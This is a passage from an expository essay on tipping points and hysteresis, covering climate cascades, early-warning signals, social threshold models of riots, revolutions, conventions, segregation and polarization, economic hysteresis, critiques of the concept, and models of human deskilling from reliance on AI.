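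Given these distances, even the complete upstream shift leaves the downstream system short of its fold if b is below about 0.51. If b is between about 0.51 and 2.7, the upstream shift tips the downstream system. Above about 2.7, the downstream system tips first, because the small upstream drift before the upstream fold is enough to tip it. The system that shifts first therefore need not be the one driving the other.

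A cascade accelerates if the downstream system reacts faster than the upstream one. The Greenland ice sheet may take millennia to collapse, while the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards, reacts faster. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the circulation, and it flows fastest while the ice sheet is collapsing. The circulation could therefore shut down completely while the ice is still melting.

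Such a shift is very hard to foresee. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) simulated a downstream system that reacted 20 times as fast as the upstream one, and tested a warning based on slowing recovery. In one set of 1,000 runs, the downstream driver changed only while the upstream system was shifting. Warnings issued before that shift began were no better than guesses, because the downstream system had not yet lost any stability. In another set, the downstream driver followed the upstream state throughout, and the warnings had some value.

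So a driver that changes over centuries can lead to a shift with warning signs that last only as long as the upstream shift. Monitoring the upstream system would help, since warnings for a single system approaching a fold did work at short range in these simulations. But both teams simulated only two systems, with one influencing the other and no influence in return. In the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, the economy, culture and states all influence one another, which is a harder case.

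### Crossing a fold without a shift

A system does not shift the moment its driver passes a fold. The valley has gone, but the ground where it was is still almost flat, so the ball rolls away slowly at first. If the driver comes back soon enough, the valley reappears in time to catch the ball. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how soon that has to be. The system avoids tipping if

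d × R × T² ≤ 16

R is the driver's peak excess over the fold, and T is the time the driver spends beyond it. The constant d, which describes how fast the system reacts, is the squared recovery rate divided by the driver's remaining distance to the fold, measured just before the fold. Because T is squared, halving the time beyond the fold allows four times the peak excess.

A few lines of algebra give the same law for the cubic model. Let u be the distance of x from −0.577, its value at the fold, and let the driver's excess over the fold rise and fall as R − ct², where t is time and c sets how sharply the driver turns round. Close to the fold,

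du/dt ≈ R − ct² + √3u²

In the borderline case, the ball ends up balanced on the returning hilltop. That solution is a straight line, u = Rt, which satisfies the equation only if c = √3R². The excess is positive for a time T = 2√(R/c), so R × T² = 4/√3, or about 2.3. If h spends 20 units of time above 0.385, it can exceed that value by only about 0.006, compared with about 0.023 if it spends 10 units there.

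The law assumes that the driver changes slowly compared with the system, that the peak excess is small, that the driver rises and falls roughly along a parabola, and that there is no noise. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber tested it on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which can shut down if haze and changes in land cover reflect too much sunlight. The reflected share is about 0.47 today, and the fold is at about 0.53. The modelled monsoon could survive a peak excess of 0.005 for about 30 years, but an excess of 0.02 for only about 15. In a borderline run with an excess of about 0.027, the limit was 12.7 years, but the formula gives about 13.6, so relying on it would have been slightly unsafe. The researchers consider the model too simple for its figures to guide policy.

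Slow systems leave more time for correction because d contains the square of the recovery rate. A system that does everything ten times as slowly as another has a d 100 times smaller and can tolerate the same excess for ten times as long. A monsoon that responded ten times as slowly could tolerate an excess of 0.005 for about 300 years instead of 30. The extra time helps only if people can reverse the driver before it runs out. Slowness is also a disadvantage in rate-induced tipping, because a slower system falls further behind a moving state.

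Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber calculate that noise can tip a system even if its driver turns back before reaching the fold, and that this becomes more likely the longer the driver stays near the fold.

Reversing the driver as fast as possible is not always safest either. In some systems the stable state moves a long way as the driver returns, and a quick reversal can leave the system too far behind to settle back into it. Ritchie and colleagues call this return tipping in their 2023 review. In their simple model, the system can tip because the reversal is too slow to escape the fold or too fast for the system to follow.

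Overshoot also affects whether cascades spread. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) applies this idea to the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic circulation. With the model's standard settings, the ice melts too slowly to push the circulation past its fold. If the ice sheet collapsed over about 1,810 to 2,355 years, the circulation could pass its fold and still recover, but it could not do so if the collapse were faster.

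### Shocks, steep responses and what warnings can show

An outside shock, such as a war or an earthquake, can change a system suddenly without any tipping point. Whether the change lasts helps to tell the cases apart. It lasts if the shock pushes the system into a second stable state, which in the cubic model at h = 0 means pushing x past 0. But a shock can also cause lasting damage without any feedback. If an earthquake breaks a dam, the reservoir stays empty until someone rebuilds the dam. In noise-induced tipping, the system's ordinary fluctuations, rather than an outside shock, push it into a second stable state, which makes the change last.

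In the lake equation with recycling strength r = 1.5 and loss rate b = 1, the response to nutrient inflow is steep but reversible. When the inflow rises by 11 per cent, from about 0.193 to 0.215, the nutrients held in algae double from 0.4 to 0.8, and they return to 0.4 when the inflow falls back.

Such a lake can also give a false warning of a fold, because at the steepest point of its response it recovers from small disturbances about 39 times more slowly than when it contains hardly any algae. Dakos and colleagues likewise note that warnings can appear before smooth transitions. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) classify transitions differently and do not expect warnings from smooth changes without a bifurcation. A steep enough change, like this lake's, can be an exception.

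A bifurcation can also be smooth. In the honeybee colony models that Proverbio and colleagues analyse, a colony shrinks gradually to zero as the death rate of its foragers rises to a critical value. Theory predicts that recovery also slows before this threshold, so slowing alone cannot show that a sudden or lasting shift is coming.

The theory of warnings is least settled for rate-induced tipping. Proverbio and colleagues do not expect the usual signals, while Dakos and colleagues think they could appear. Either can be right, depending on the system. In the solvable example above, once y replaces x, the constant speed r acts like a driver with a fold at r = 1, so recovery slows as r approaches 1. But *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the usual signals rose both in runs that tipped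 and in runs that did not. A new indicator, sensitive to how badly a system was tracking its moving state, separated the two groups better.

In the table, a warning means slower recovery from small disturbances before the shift.

| Type of change | Abrupt? | Hysteresis? | Does theory predict a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow passage through a fold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smooth bifurcation, as in the bee models | No | No, provided some bees survive | Yes |
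| Noise-induced tipping | Yes | Yes, if the new state is stable | Not of the decisive push, though slowing may show that the risk is growing |
| Rate-induced tipping | Usually | Only if there is a second stable state | Sometimes, but the usual signals are unreliable |
| Downstream shift in a cascade | Yes, if the downstream system is fast | Yes, if it has a second stable state | Little or none if pressure rises only during the upstream shift |
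| Fold crossed briefly and safely | No lasting shift | The second state exists, but the system does not settle there | Yes, but the expected shift does not follow |
| Outside shock | Yes | Only if it pushes the system into a second stable state | No |
| Steep but reversible response | It can look abrupt | No | Yes, if the response is steep enough |

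## Evidence that economies and political systems shift abruptly and do not shift back

The reinforcing feedback in a society often comes from people watching one another, rather than from plants and light as in a lake. Joining a strike, leaving a neighbourhood or criticising a government becomes safer or more attractive when others are already doing it. Sociologists and economists have modelled such feedbacks since the 1970s, and their models readily produce both sudden shifts and hysteresis. Evidence about real people is harder to get, because researchers have to show both that a society changed suddenly and that it stayed changed after the cause had gone.

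### How one person can stop a riot

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Thresholds differ because people have different things to gain and lose. The police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large riot, so cautious people wait until more people are rioting.

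Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, then the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join and the riot would end there.

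The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, but Granovetter notes that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. We therefore can't reliably infer what the people in a crowd want from what the crowd does.

Another of Granovetter's examples contains a fold. The thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and their spread, measured by the standard deviation, varies. When the spread is small, hardly anyone is willing to start. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six. The fold is at that value, and just beyond it the number jumps to nearly 100.

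Granovetter's rioters never go home, so we cannot use this version to work out what would end the riot. Suppose instead that people leave when the number of rioters falls below their threshold, and that the government can raise the average threshold by making arrests more likely. If the standard deviation stays at 12.2, the riot breaks out when the average threshold falls to about 25. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the riot ends only when the average rises to about 75. Between these two values, a quiet square and a full riot are both stable. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on similar models at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he also found that they could have several equilibria, and applied them to subjects ranging from applause to bank runs.

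In the example with evenly spread thresholds, chance strongly affects whether a riot grows. Granovetter calculated what would happen if crowds of 100 gathered at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent was equally common. About 37 per cent of crowds would have nobody willing to start a riot, and about 14 per cent would have one person willing to start but nobody willing to go second. About half of the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city could turn into large riots.

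Real crowds may be more predictable than this, because people do not follow exact rules. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a small chance of joining too early or holding back too long. Eventually someone joins by mistake and bridges a gap in the thresholds, which removes most of the unpredictability. A riot can also start by accident in a crowd where nobody is willing to go first. Both effects grow with the size of the group, so one person's threshold should matter much less in a whole country than in Granovetter's square.

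### Hidden preferences and the revolutions of 1989

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used a similar model to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. It is based on preference falsification, Kuran's term for publicly supporting something one privately dislikes. When people in the model choose a side in public, they gain more from joining one that already has many supporters, but they dislike misrepresenting their own views.

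A version with invented numbers shows what can follow. Let private views run from 0 for a firm supporter of the government to 1 for a firm opponent. Suppose that the reward for backing a side equals its share of public support, and that complete honesty is worth 0.8. A person with private view x then joins the opposition when its share of the population passes

0.5 + 0.8 × (0.5 − x)

If everyone's private view is 0.8, everyone would prefer a different government, but each person will say so only once 26 per cent of the population already does. The government therefore appears to have unanimous support. If some event raises visible opposition above 26 per cent, everyone else joins it, although nobody's private view has changed.

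Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. In Leipzig, a few thousand people joined the Monday demonstrations in September 1989. About 70,000 marched on 9 October. The security forces did not shoot, so later marches drew several hundred thousand. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Soviet reforms had already made protest look less dangerous, and each government that fell encouraged protesters in the next country.

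Such shifts surprise observers because the information needed to predict them is private. A survey in a dictatorship mostly records what people think is safe to say. Even dissidents know only their own thresholds. One of Kuran's main examples from before 1989 is Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive the unrest.

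Afterwards, the same revolution looks inevitable. Once it is safe to complain, people reveal grievances they had hidden for years, and historians can build almost any explanation from them. People who changed sides late also have a reason to claim they always opposed the old regime. An essay in The New York Review of Books on histories of 1989 notes that Poles and Catholics tend to credit the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians credit the Hungarian communists who opened their border.

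The theory is hard to test for much the same reason. Hidden opposition can explain a sudden revolution, and fear can explain why none occurred, so a researcher needs an independent measure of what people privately thought. Lohmann reviewed a book on the East German revolution and praised its systematic use of survey data, but saw problems with those data. Interviews held after a revolution cannot fully establish what people would have said, or dared to do, before it.

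The events of 1989 are strong evidence that political systems can shift abruptly, but much weaker evidence of hysteresis, because the old conditions never came back. The communist governments had relied on the threat of Soviet force, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Nobody knows whether the new governments would have survived if that threat had returned in 1990. Kuran explains that revolutionary governments repress people because their leaders have seen how quickly support for the old government collapsed and fear that the same could happen to them. This suggests that the leaders, at least, do not count on the shift being permanent.

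### An experiment on social conventions

Experimenters can vary the size of a dissenting group while holding everything else constant, which historians cannot do. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name.

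The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to use a different name every time. In each of five pairs of groups, this committed minority made up less than 25 per cent of one group and between 25 and 31 per cent of the other. The smaller minorities failed in all five groups, where on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. The larger minorities won over a majority in all five. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

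A committed minority well short of half the group can get a new name adopted because people judge what is normal from their recent encounters. In the researchers' model, a participant remembers about 12 encounters and uses the name that would have worked best in them. If 25 per cent of the group is committed to the new name, a participant has roughly a 1.4 per cent chance of having met committed people in at least seven of those encounters. If only 15 per cent is committed, the chance is about 0.07 per cent. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, so the new name can spread from a small number of early converts, but it dies out if there are far fewer.

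Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. Earlier theories and field studies had suggested anything from 10 to 40 per cent, and in the model the figure depends on how long people remember. Choosing a name for a face is also a very mild test of conformity. People may have moral or emotional reasons to defend an established custom, though adding a bias towards the old convention to the model made the necessary minority only slightly larger.

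The experiment is good evidence of a threshold, even with only ten groups. It also comes close to showing two stable states. Participants earned more when they agreed on a name, whichever name it was, and the first convention had survived without any committed supporters, so the second probably would have too. But the researchers did not report removing the committed people to see whether the groups kept the new name, which would have tested for hysteresis.

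### Neighbourhood tipping in American cities

Schelling also proposed that a neighbourhood could tip from racially mixed to segregated even if few residents wanted segregation, because each departure changes the neighbourhood for those who remain. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008) looked for such tipping in American census records from 1970 to 2000. The study was observational, so they could not control who moved where.

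The analysis begins with a model that has a fold. White households in the model will pay less for a home once the minority share of the neighbourhood passes some level. As more minority families look for homes in the city, the neighbourhood first changes gradually and stays mixed. At a critical minority share, the stable mixed state disappears and the remaining white households leave. If minority demand then fell back to its earlier level, the neighbourhood would usually keep changing, because it would already be past the unstable state.

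The census data cover about 36,000 to 40,000 tracts in each decade, each with about 4,000 people. For each city, Card and colleagues estimated the minority share at which white population growth dropped most clearly. They used two thirds of the tracts to find this point and the remaining third to measure the drop, because measuring it in the same tracts would have exaggerated it. Most of the tipping points lay between 5 and 20 per cent.

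Over the following ten years, white population growth was lower in tracts just above the tipping point than in tracts just below it. The difference, as a share of the tract's initial population, was 12 percentage points in the 1970s (480 residents in a tract of 4,000), 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. Tipping points were higher in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant attitudes, as the model predicts.

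Other parts of the pattern fit the model less well. In the model, minority families move into the homes that white families leave, but in the data minority population growth hardly changed at the tipping point. Instead, total population growth and the building of new homes fell. Pittsburgh in the 1980s showed a smooth curve with no jump. An earlier study of the same data by William Easterly had concluded that neighbourhoods change smoothly. Because the census is taken only every ten years, a break in these figures could reflect a rush of departures or a steady drift over a decade.

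Card, Mas and Rothstein later asked whether all mixed neighbourhoods are unstable. They found that tipping was one-sided, since neighbourhoods below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents. This supports the idea that a mixed neighbourhood can be stable, and it means that a city can keep such neighbourhoods without constant effort as long as they remain below the tipping point. The tipping point may depend on more than racial attitudes. Blair (2023), in *Beyond Racial Attitudes*, estimated tipping points for 38,000 tracts and examined how far households' options elsewhere explain white flight.

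These results show a jump, but none of them tests for hysteresis, the model's prediction that a neighbourhood would not shift back if minority demand returned to its old level. A test would require neighbourhoods where demand rose past the tipping point and later fell back. Minority populations grew in most American cities throughout the period, so the census mainly recorded the effects of rising demand.

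### Polarization in simulated legislatures

The clearest hysteresis in this field comes from computer simulations. In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) simulated a legislature of 100 members, divided equally between two parties, whose opinions on ten issues were initially unrelated to party. Members met in random pairs and judged how different they were by both party and opinions. A member usually moved closer to a colleague who seemed similar and further away from one who seemed too different.

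The researchers slowly raised the importance of party loyalty in these judgements. Polarization stayed low at first, then jumped as all ten issues lined up with party. When the researchers lowered loyalty again, the parties reunited only after it had fallen far below the level at which they split. By then, members disagreed about so much that they no longer needed party labels to dislike one another. In this case, members were fairly tolerant of disagreement, with intolerance at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.3, the parties stayed apart even if loyalty fell to zero.

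Macy and colleagues then tested whether a shared threat could bring the parties together. They added an eleventh issue, such as a pandemic or an attack, on which everyone initially agreed. The threat almost always reversed polarization if members gave it enough weight, and almost never did if they gave it too little. Between these levels, the result depended on how polarized the legislature already was when the threat arrived, and could also depend on chance. In two runs with identical settings, one legislature reunited and the other split completely. When a threat failed to unite the members, they came to disagree about the threat too. The researchers compare this to how wearing a mask became a sign of party loyalty during the COVID-19 pandemic.

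These results show what can follow from a set of assumptions, and Macy and colleagues do not claim that the model predicts accurately. The results depend heavily on the assumption that disagreement pushes people further apart, because this keeps the parties separate after loyalty has weakened. The model also leaves out constituents, lobbyists and leaders, any of whom might pull a real legislature back together or drive it further apart.

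Two other models give similar results in different ways. Lu, Gao and Szymanski (2019), in *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government*, fit an equation for polarization to voting in the United States Congress. In one range of settings, polarization settles at a moderate level wherever it starts. In another, it moves to zero or to its maximum, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, find two stable conditions, one with weak group identities and mixed social circles and the other with strong identities and uniform groups. In their model, digital media can push society into the second condition by making it easier to find like-minded people, and making it harder again does not readily reverse the change.

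Agreement among models makes the mechanism more plausible, but it is not independent evidence that any country has crossed such a threshold. The Congress model is closest to real data because it reproduces voting records well. But Congress has only one history, and many equations could fit that history while predicting different outcomes if the pressures behind polarization eased.

### What economists mean by hysteresis

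Economists have better data on persistence, but they generally use "hysteresis" to mean that a temporary shock has lasting effects, whether or not the economy has two stable states.

The modern discussion began with European unemployment, which rose from about 3 per cent in the early 1970s to about 11 per cent in the mid-1980s. Shocks such as jumps in the oil price seemed to have caused the rise, but they could not easily explain why unemployment stayed high for so long. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers proposed in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (1986) that workers with jobs, whom they called insiders, negotiate wages mainly to protect themselves.

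Suppose that 100 workers negotiate a wage at which their employer expects to need exactly 100 people. Demand falls unexpectedly and the employer lays off ten. The remaining 90 now do the negotiating. When demand recovers as expected, they can ask for a higher wage and still all keep their jobs, so the employer goes on needing 90. In its simplest form, the model is

employment this year = employment last year + this year's surprise

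In this equation, employment stays at 90 until another surprise moves it. A favourable surprise that adds ten jobs would restore it to 100, because the new workers would become insiders too. In the picture of the ball and the valley, the ground is flat and the ball stays wherever the last push left it. There is no threshold or second valley, so an equal push in the opposite direction returns the ball to where it was. At a fold, by contrast, reversing the last small change in the driver has almost no effect.

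Blanchard and Summers acknowledged that they used "hysteresis" loosely, to include cases where employment did recover, but very slowly. If 95 per cent of a shock carries over from each year to the next, about 60 per cent of it remains after ten years and 8 per cent after fifty. Someone who loses a job at 50 may see little difference between such a slow recovery and a permanent loss. In Britain, unemployment fell from about 11 per cent in the mid-1980s to about 5 per cent in the early 2000s. This rules out a permanent trap, but it does not show which explanation is right, because Britain also weakened its trade unions over that period.

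Danny Yagan's *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (2019) is an observational study that uses much more detailed data. It follows Americans through tax records, comparing people who had been similar in age, earnings and industry before the recession but lived in places that it hit to different degrees. For each extra percentage point that local unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, working-age residents were more than 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015.

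By 2015, the economy appeared to have recovered, judging by unemployment rates. But those rates exclude people without jobs who are not looking for work, and many of those affected had stopped looking. Yagan estimated that the recession's lasting effects accounted for more than half of the fall in American employment between 2007 and 2015, after allowing for the ageing of the population.

These effects may have faded later. By the end of 2019, the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job had returned to about its pre-recession level. But younger workers had replaced some of the people in Yagan's study by then, so the overall rate could recover even if many of those who lost their jobs never did.

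In *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review of the wider evidence, Valerie Cerra, Antonio Fatás and Sweta Saxena (2023) argue that recessions often leave national output permanently below its earlier path, because firms cut investment and research and workers lose skills or leave the labour force. Measuring such a loss requires estimating how the economy would have grown without the recession, which is harder if the recession followed an unsustainable boom. The review also considers whether keeping demand high in good times could have permanent benefits.

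That possibility fits flat ground better than two valleys. If an economy has two stable states, small shocks should fade and only those above a certain size should have a lasting effect. On flat ground, every shock, good or bad, should have a lasting effect in proportion to its size. Yagan's main figure is an average effect for each percentage point, so it cannot be used to distinguish between the two. The economic evidence is strong that a temporary shock can do lasting harm, but it gives little support to the idea that economies have a hidden threshold.

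### Objections to the idea of social tipping points

In *Social tipping points everywhere?*, Manjana Milkoreit (2023) reviewed research that treats social tipping points as possible solutions to climate change, and criticised the growing use of the term. This research usually describes tipping points as desirable, such as the moment when clean technology starts to spread by itself. Milkoreit found that researchers often applied the label before showing that the change had the necessary properties. In earlier work, Milkoreit and colleagues had identified four such properties: several stable states, disproportionate change, feedbacks that drive the change, and limited reversibility.

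A rapid change alone does not meet that standard. Sales of a new product can rise steeply simply because its price keeps falling, and they would drop again if the price went back up. Calling this a tipping point suggests that governments could withdraw their support after a certain date and feedback would complete the change. If there is no second stable state, the change would stall or reverse once support ended.

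Robert Kopp and colleagues (2025) object to the term more broadly in *"Tipping points" confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. They argue that it lumps together very different natural and social processes. They also doubt that it helps people to act, because nobody knows exactly where most thresholds lie and a published figure can look like a safe limit. *Global Tipping Points* (2023), an international report otherwise sympathetic to the concept, points out that failed predictions of mass famine and of an imminent peak in oil production left the public distrustful.

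The studies of conventions, neighbourhoods and polarization define "tipping point" differently. Centola and colleagues use the term for the size of a committed minority. Card and colleagues use it for the minority share at which a stable mixed neighbourhood disappears, and note that other researchers often use it for an unstable state instead. Macy and colleagues reserve it for a sudden acceleration accompanied by hysteresis. A policymaker who read that all three studies had found tipping points could easily mistake them for evidence of changes that are hard to reverse.

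Defenders of the concept can reply that the term should be limited to changes that have a reinforcing feedback, a threshold and lasting effects. This stricter definition would still allow researchers to compare changes in lakes with changes in legislatures. An uncertain threshold can also be a good reason for caution, just as people buy fire insurance without knowing when a fire will start. Some social research already meets much of Milkoreit's standard, since Centola and colleagues specified the feedback, predicted the threshold and then tested it.

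The objection about labels is hard to answer because so few studies check whether a change is reversible. Kopp and colleagues are less convincing if they mean that thresholds should play no part in policy, since a real threshold would change what a sensible government does. But a government also needs to know which feedback is driving the change and what would weaken it, and the phrase "tipping point" doesn't specify either.

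### What would count as proof

Proving that a society has alternative stable states would require the same kinds of evidence as proving it for a lake. Researchers would need to find either similar societies that stay in different states under the same conditions, or a shift that persists after its cause is gone. They would also need to measure the feedbacks and show that they are strong enough to maintain each state.

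Such shifts are harder to demonstrate in human societies. Countries that look alike differ in their institutions, wealth and history, any of which could explain why they behave differently. Finding many societies clustered around two conditions is a useful hint, but Dakos and colleagues caution that an outside influence such as the seasons can also produce separate clusters. People also remember earlier crises, so when a driver rises a second time, the society it affects is not quite the same. Even the date of a shift may be unclear. Global Tipping Points gives the example of a fishing community that turns to other work and eventually stops thinking of itself as a fishing community. A survey might record the change in work, but regular data on the change in identity is unlikely to exist.

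Some conventions show that societies can have alternative stable states. People drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France, though nothing about the two countries makes either side better. Any driver who ignores the local convention risks a crash, so each convention maintains itself. Sweden switched from left to right on a single morning in September 1967 and has not switched back. The Swedish case is not evidence that gradual pressure can push a society past a hidden fold, because the government planned the change for years and announced the date.

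The larger political and economic cases do not establish hysteresis, mainly because the earlier conditions never returned or because nobody tested whether the change would persist if they did.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Was the shift abrupt? | Did it last after the cause had gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's change of driving side | Historical | Yes, by government decision | Yes |
| Naming conventions (Centola and colleagues) | Experiment | Yes | Likely, but not tested |
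| Revolutions of 1989 | Historical | Yes | Unknown, because Soviet power did not return |
| Neighbourhood change (Card and colleagues) | Observational | Growth rates differed sharply across a threshold | Not tested |
| Political polarization (Macy and colleagues) | Simulation | Yes | Yes, within the model |
| European unemployment after the 1970s | Observational | No, it rose over about a decade | For years, though it later fell in Britain |
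| American employment after 2007 | Observational | Yes, in response to a recession | For at least six years, with no evidence of a second stable state |

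## Models in which reliance on AI jumps and resists reversal

People who hand work to an AI system get less practice at doing it themselves. As their skill declines, working alone becomes slower or gives worse results, which makes AI more attractive the next time. In 2026 several researchers built this reinforcing feedback into formal models to see whether it could give a population two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill and the other with heavy AI use and low skill.

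In most of these models, the state variable is the share of people who rely on AI or their skill without it, and the driver is how useful or available AI is. The models can show whether reliance grows smoothly or jumps at a fold, as the state of a lake can, and whether people would go back to working without AI if it became less useful or more expensive.

### Evidence that people lose skills

One of the few direct measurements comes from medicine. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some use AI software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They counted only colonoscopies done without it, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the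 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

The study was not a randomized trial. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the fall could also be explained by a change in the patients, the season or a longer-term trend. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other direct study of whether clinicians lose skill after using AI.

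By contrast, in a study of six endoscopists, those who had trained with detection software did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). Evidence on both learning and deskilling is still scarce, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report on a prospective Norwegian trial.

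The best-known study of students covers an even shorter period. Bastani and colleagues (2025) let high school students use OpenAI's GPT-4 in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. According to *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), students with unrestricted access later scored 17 per cent lower than a control group in an exam without AI. Other students used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and their scores showed no such decline.

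These students were still learning the material, so the gap may reflect skill they never acquired, whereas the endoscopists seem to have lost skill they already had. The difference matters because the speeds of learning and forgetting have quite different effects in some of the models.

Researchers know more about how unused skills fade in general. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies and estimated that half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. But the people in those studies had stopped practising, while many AI users still do part of the work themselves.

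There is less evidence that lower skill then leads to more reliance. Krakauer cites research in which people who hand over one task become more likely to hand over the next. He also cites airline pilots who, with few chances to fly by hand, lose confidence and come to prefer the autopilot. These findings make the feedback plausible but do not show that it is strong enough to create a second stable state.

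### A population that copies whatever pays

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, imagine a population in which each person does a task either alone or with AI. With their main settings, someone working alone earns a payoff equal to their skill, s, which lies between 0 and 1. Someone using AI earns

b − cx

Here b is the benefit of AI, x is the share of people using it, and c is the strength of a crowding penalty. Crowding matters where people value originality. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, access to AI improved the ratings of individual short stories but made the stories more alike, so an AI-assisted story stands out less as more people use AI.

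Skill rises towards 1 while a person works alone and falls towards 0 while they use AI, at a speed ε:

ds/dt = ε(1 − s) when working alone

ds/dt = −εs when using AI

People occasionally compare their payoff with someone else's and tend to copy the way of working with the higher payoff. A few switch at random.

The simplest version of the model gives everyone who works alone the population's average skill, which settles at 1 − x. The advantage of AI over working alone is then

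b − cx − (1 − x) = b − 1 + (1 − c)x

If c is less than 1, each new user makes AI more attractive to everyone else, because the loss of skill lowers the payoff of working alone by more than crowding lowers the payoff of AI. This can produce two stable states. If c is more than 1, crowding is the stronger effect and damps changes in AI use, so the population settles on a mixture. For example, if c is 1.2 and b is 1.1, half the people use AI and both ways of working have the same payoff. Hysteresis therefore requires the effect of skill loss to outweigh crowding by at least a small margin, because random switching makes the two states less distinct. If m is the rate of random switching, 1 − c has to be greater than 8m.

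Frigerio and colleagues set c to 0.25 and m to 0.002. As b slowly rises, few people use AI until b reaches about 0.925. At this fold, adoption jumps from about 5 per cent to more than 99 per cent, and average skill collapses. If b then falls, adoption stays high until b reaches about 0.325.

The jump makes people worse off. Those working alone earn about 0.95 just before it, but afterward nearly everyone uses AI and earns about 0.68, because the crowding cost applies almost in full. Nobody can regain the higher earnings by going back to working alone, because they have lost their own skill.

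### Why the loop shrinks when individuals differ

The simple version exaggerates the hysteresis, because people who work alone are usually more skilled than average. They have been practising while the AI users have not. As AI spreads, average skill falls, but the payoff of working alone depends on the skill of those who still do so, which falls less.

How much less depends on a ratio, ρ, which is the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people change their way of working. If people switch often, everyone has had a similar amount of practice and the simple version is roughly right. If they rarely switch, those who work alone stay close to full skill whatever others do. The condition for two stable states becomes

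1/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

When ρ is 1, the reinforcing effect of skill loss is half as strong. The folds move to about 0.96 and 0.79, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.17. Simulations of 4,000 individuals gave similar results. When ρ is more than about 2.8, the gap disappears, and adoption rises and falls along the same path.

Researchers could estimate ρ from records of AI use and tests of unaided skill. With Krakauer's 48-day half-life for a cognitive skill, ρ reaches 2.8 if a person's present choice predicts their later choices for about six months. This calculation is only illustrative because the crowding cost is an invented number. But six months is not unusually long to keep a working habit, so this kind of hysteresis could easily be absent in practice.

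Losing the hysteresis has its own drawback. Where people rarely switch, the population divides into highly skilled people who work alone and AI users with almost no skill. Average skill may match that of a population where everyone is moderately skilled, so the average would not reveal the division.

Helping AI users keep some of their skill would also remove the second stable state. With ρ at 1 and the other settings unchanged, this happens if long-term users keep at least 47 per cent of full skill. Making AI output more varied, however, could make reliance harder to reverse, because crowding is one of the things that would drive people back to working alone. Lowering the crowding cost from 0.25 to 0.10 moves the lower fold from 0.79 to 0.65. It barely changes the upper fold, because there is little crowding when few people use AI.

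### The speed of relearning and the way back

Lambiotte (2026) independently developed a closely related model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. The basic version has no crowding and almost no random switching. A population of experts, all with a skill of 1, adopts AI when AI's benefit exceeds 1, the point at which AI-assisted work becomes better than expert work.

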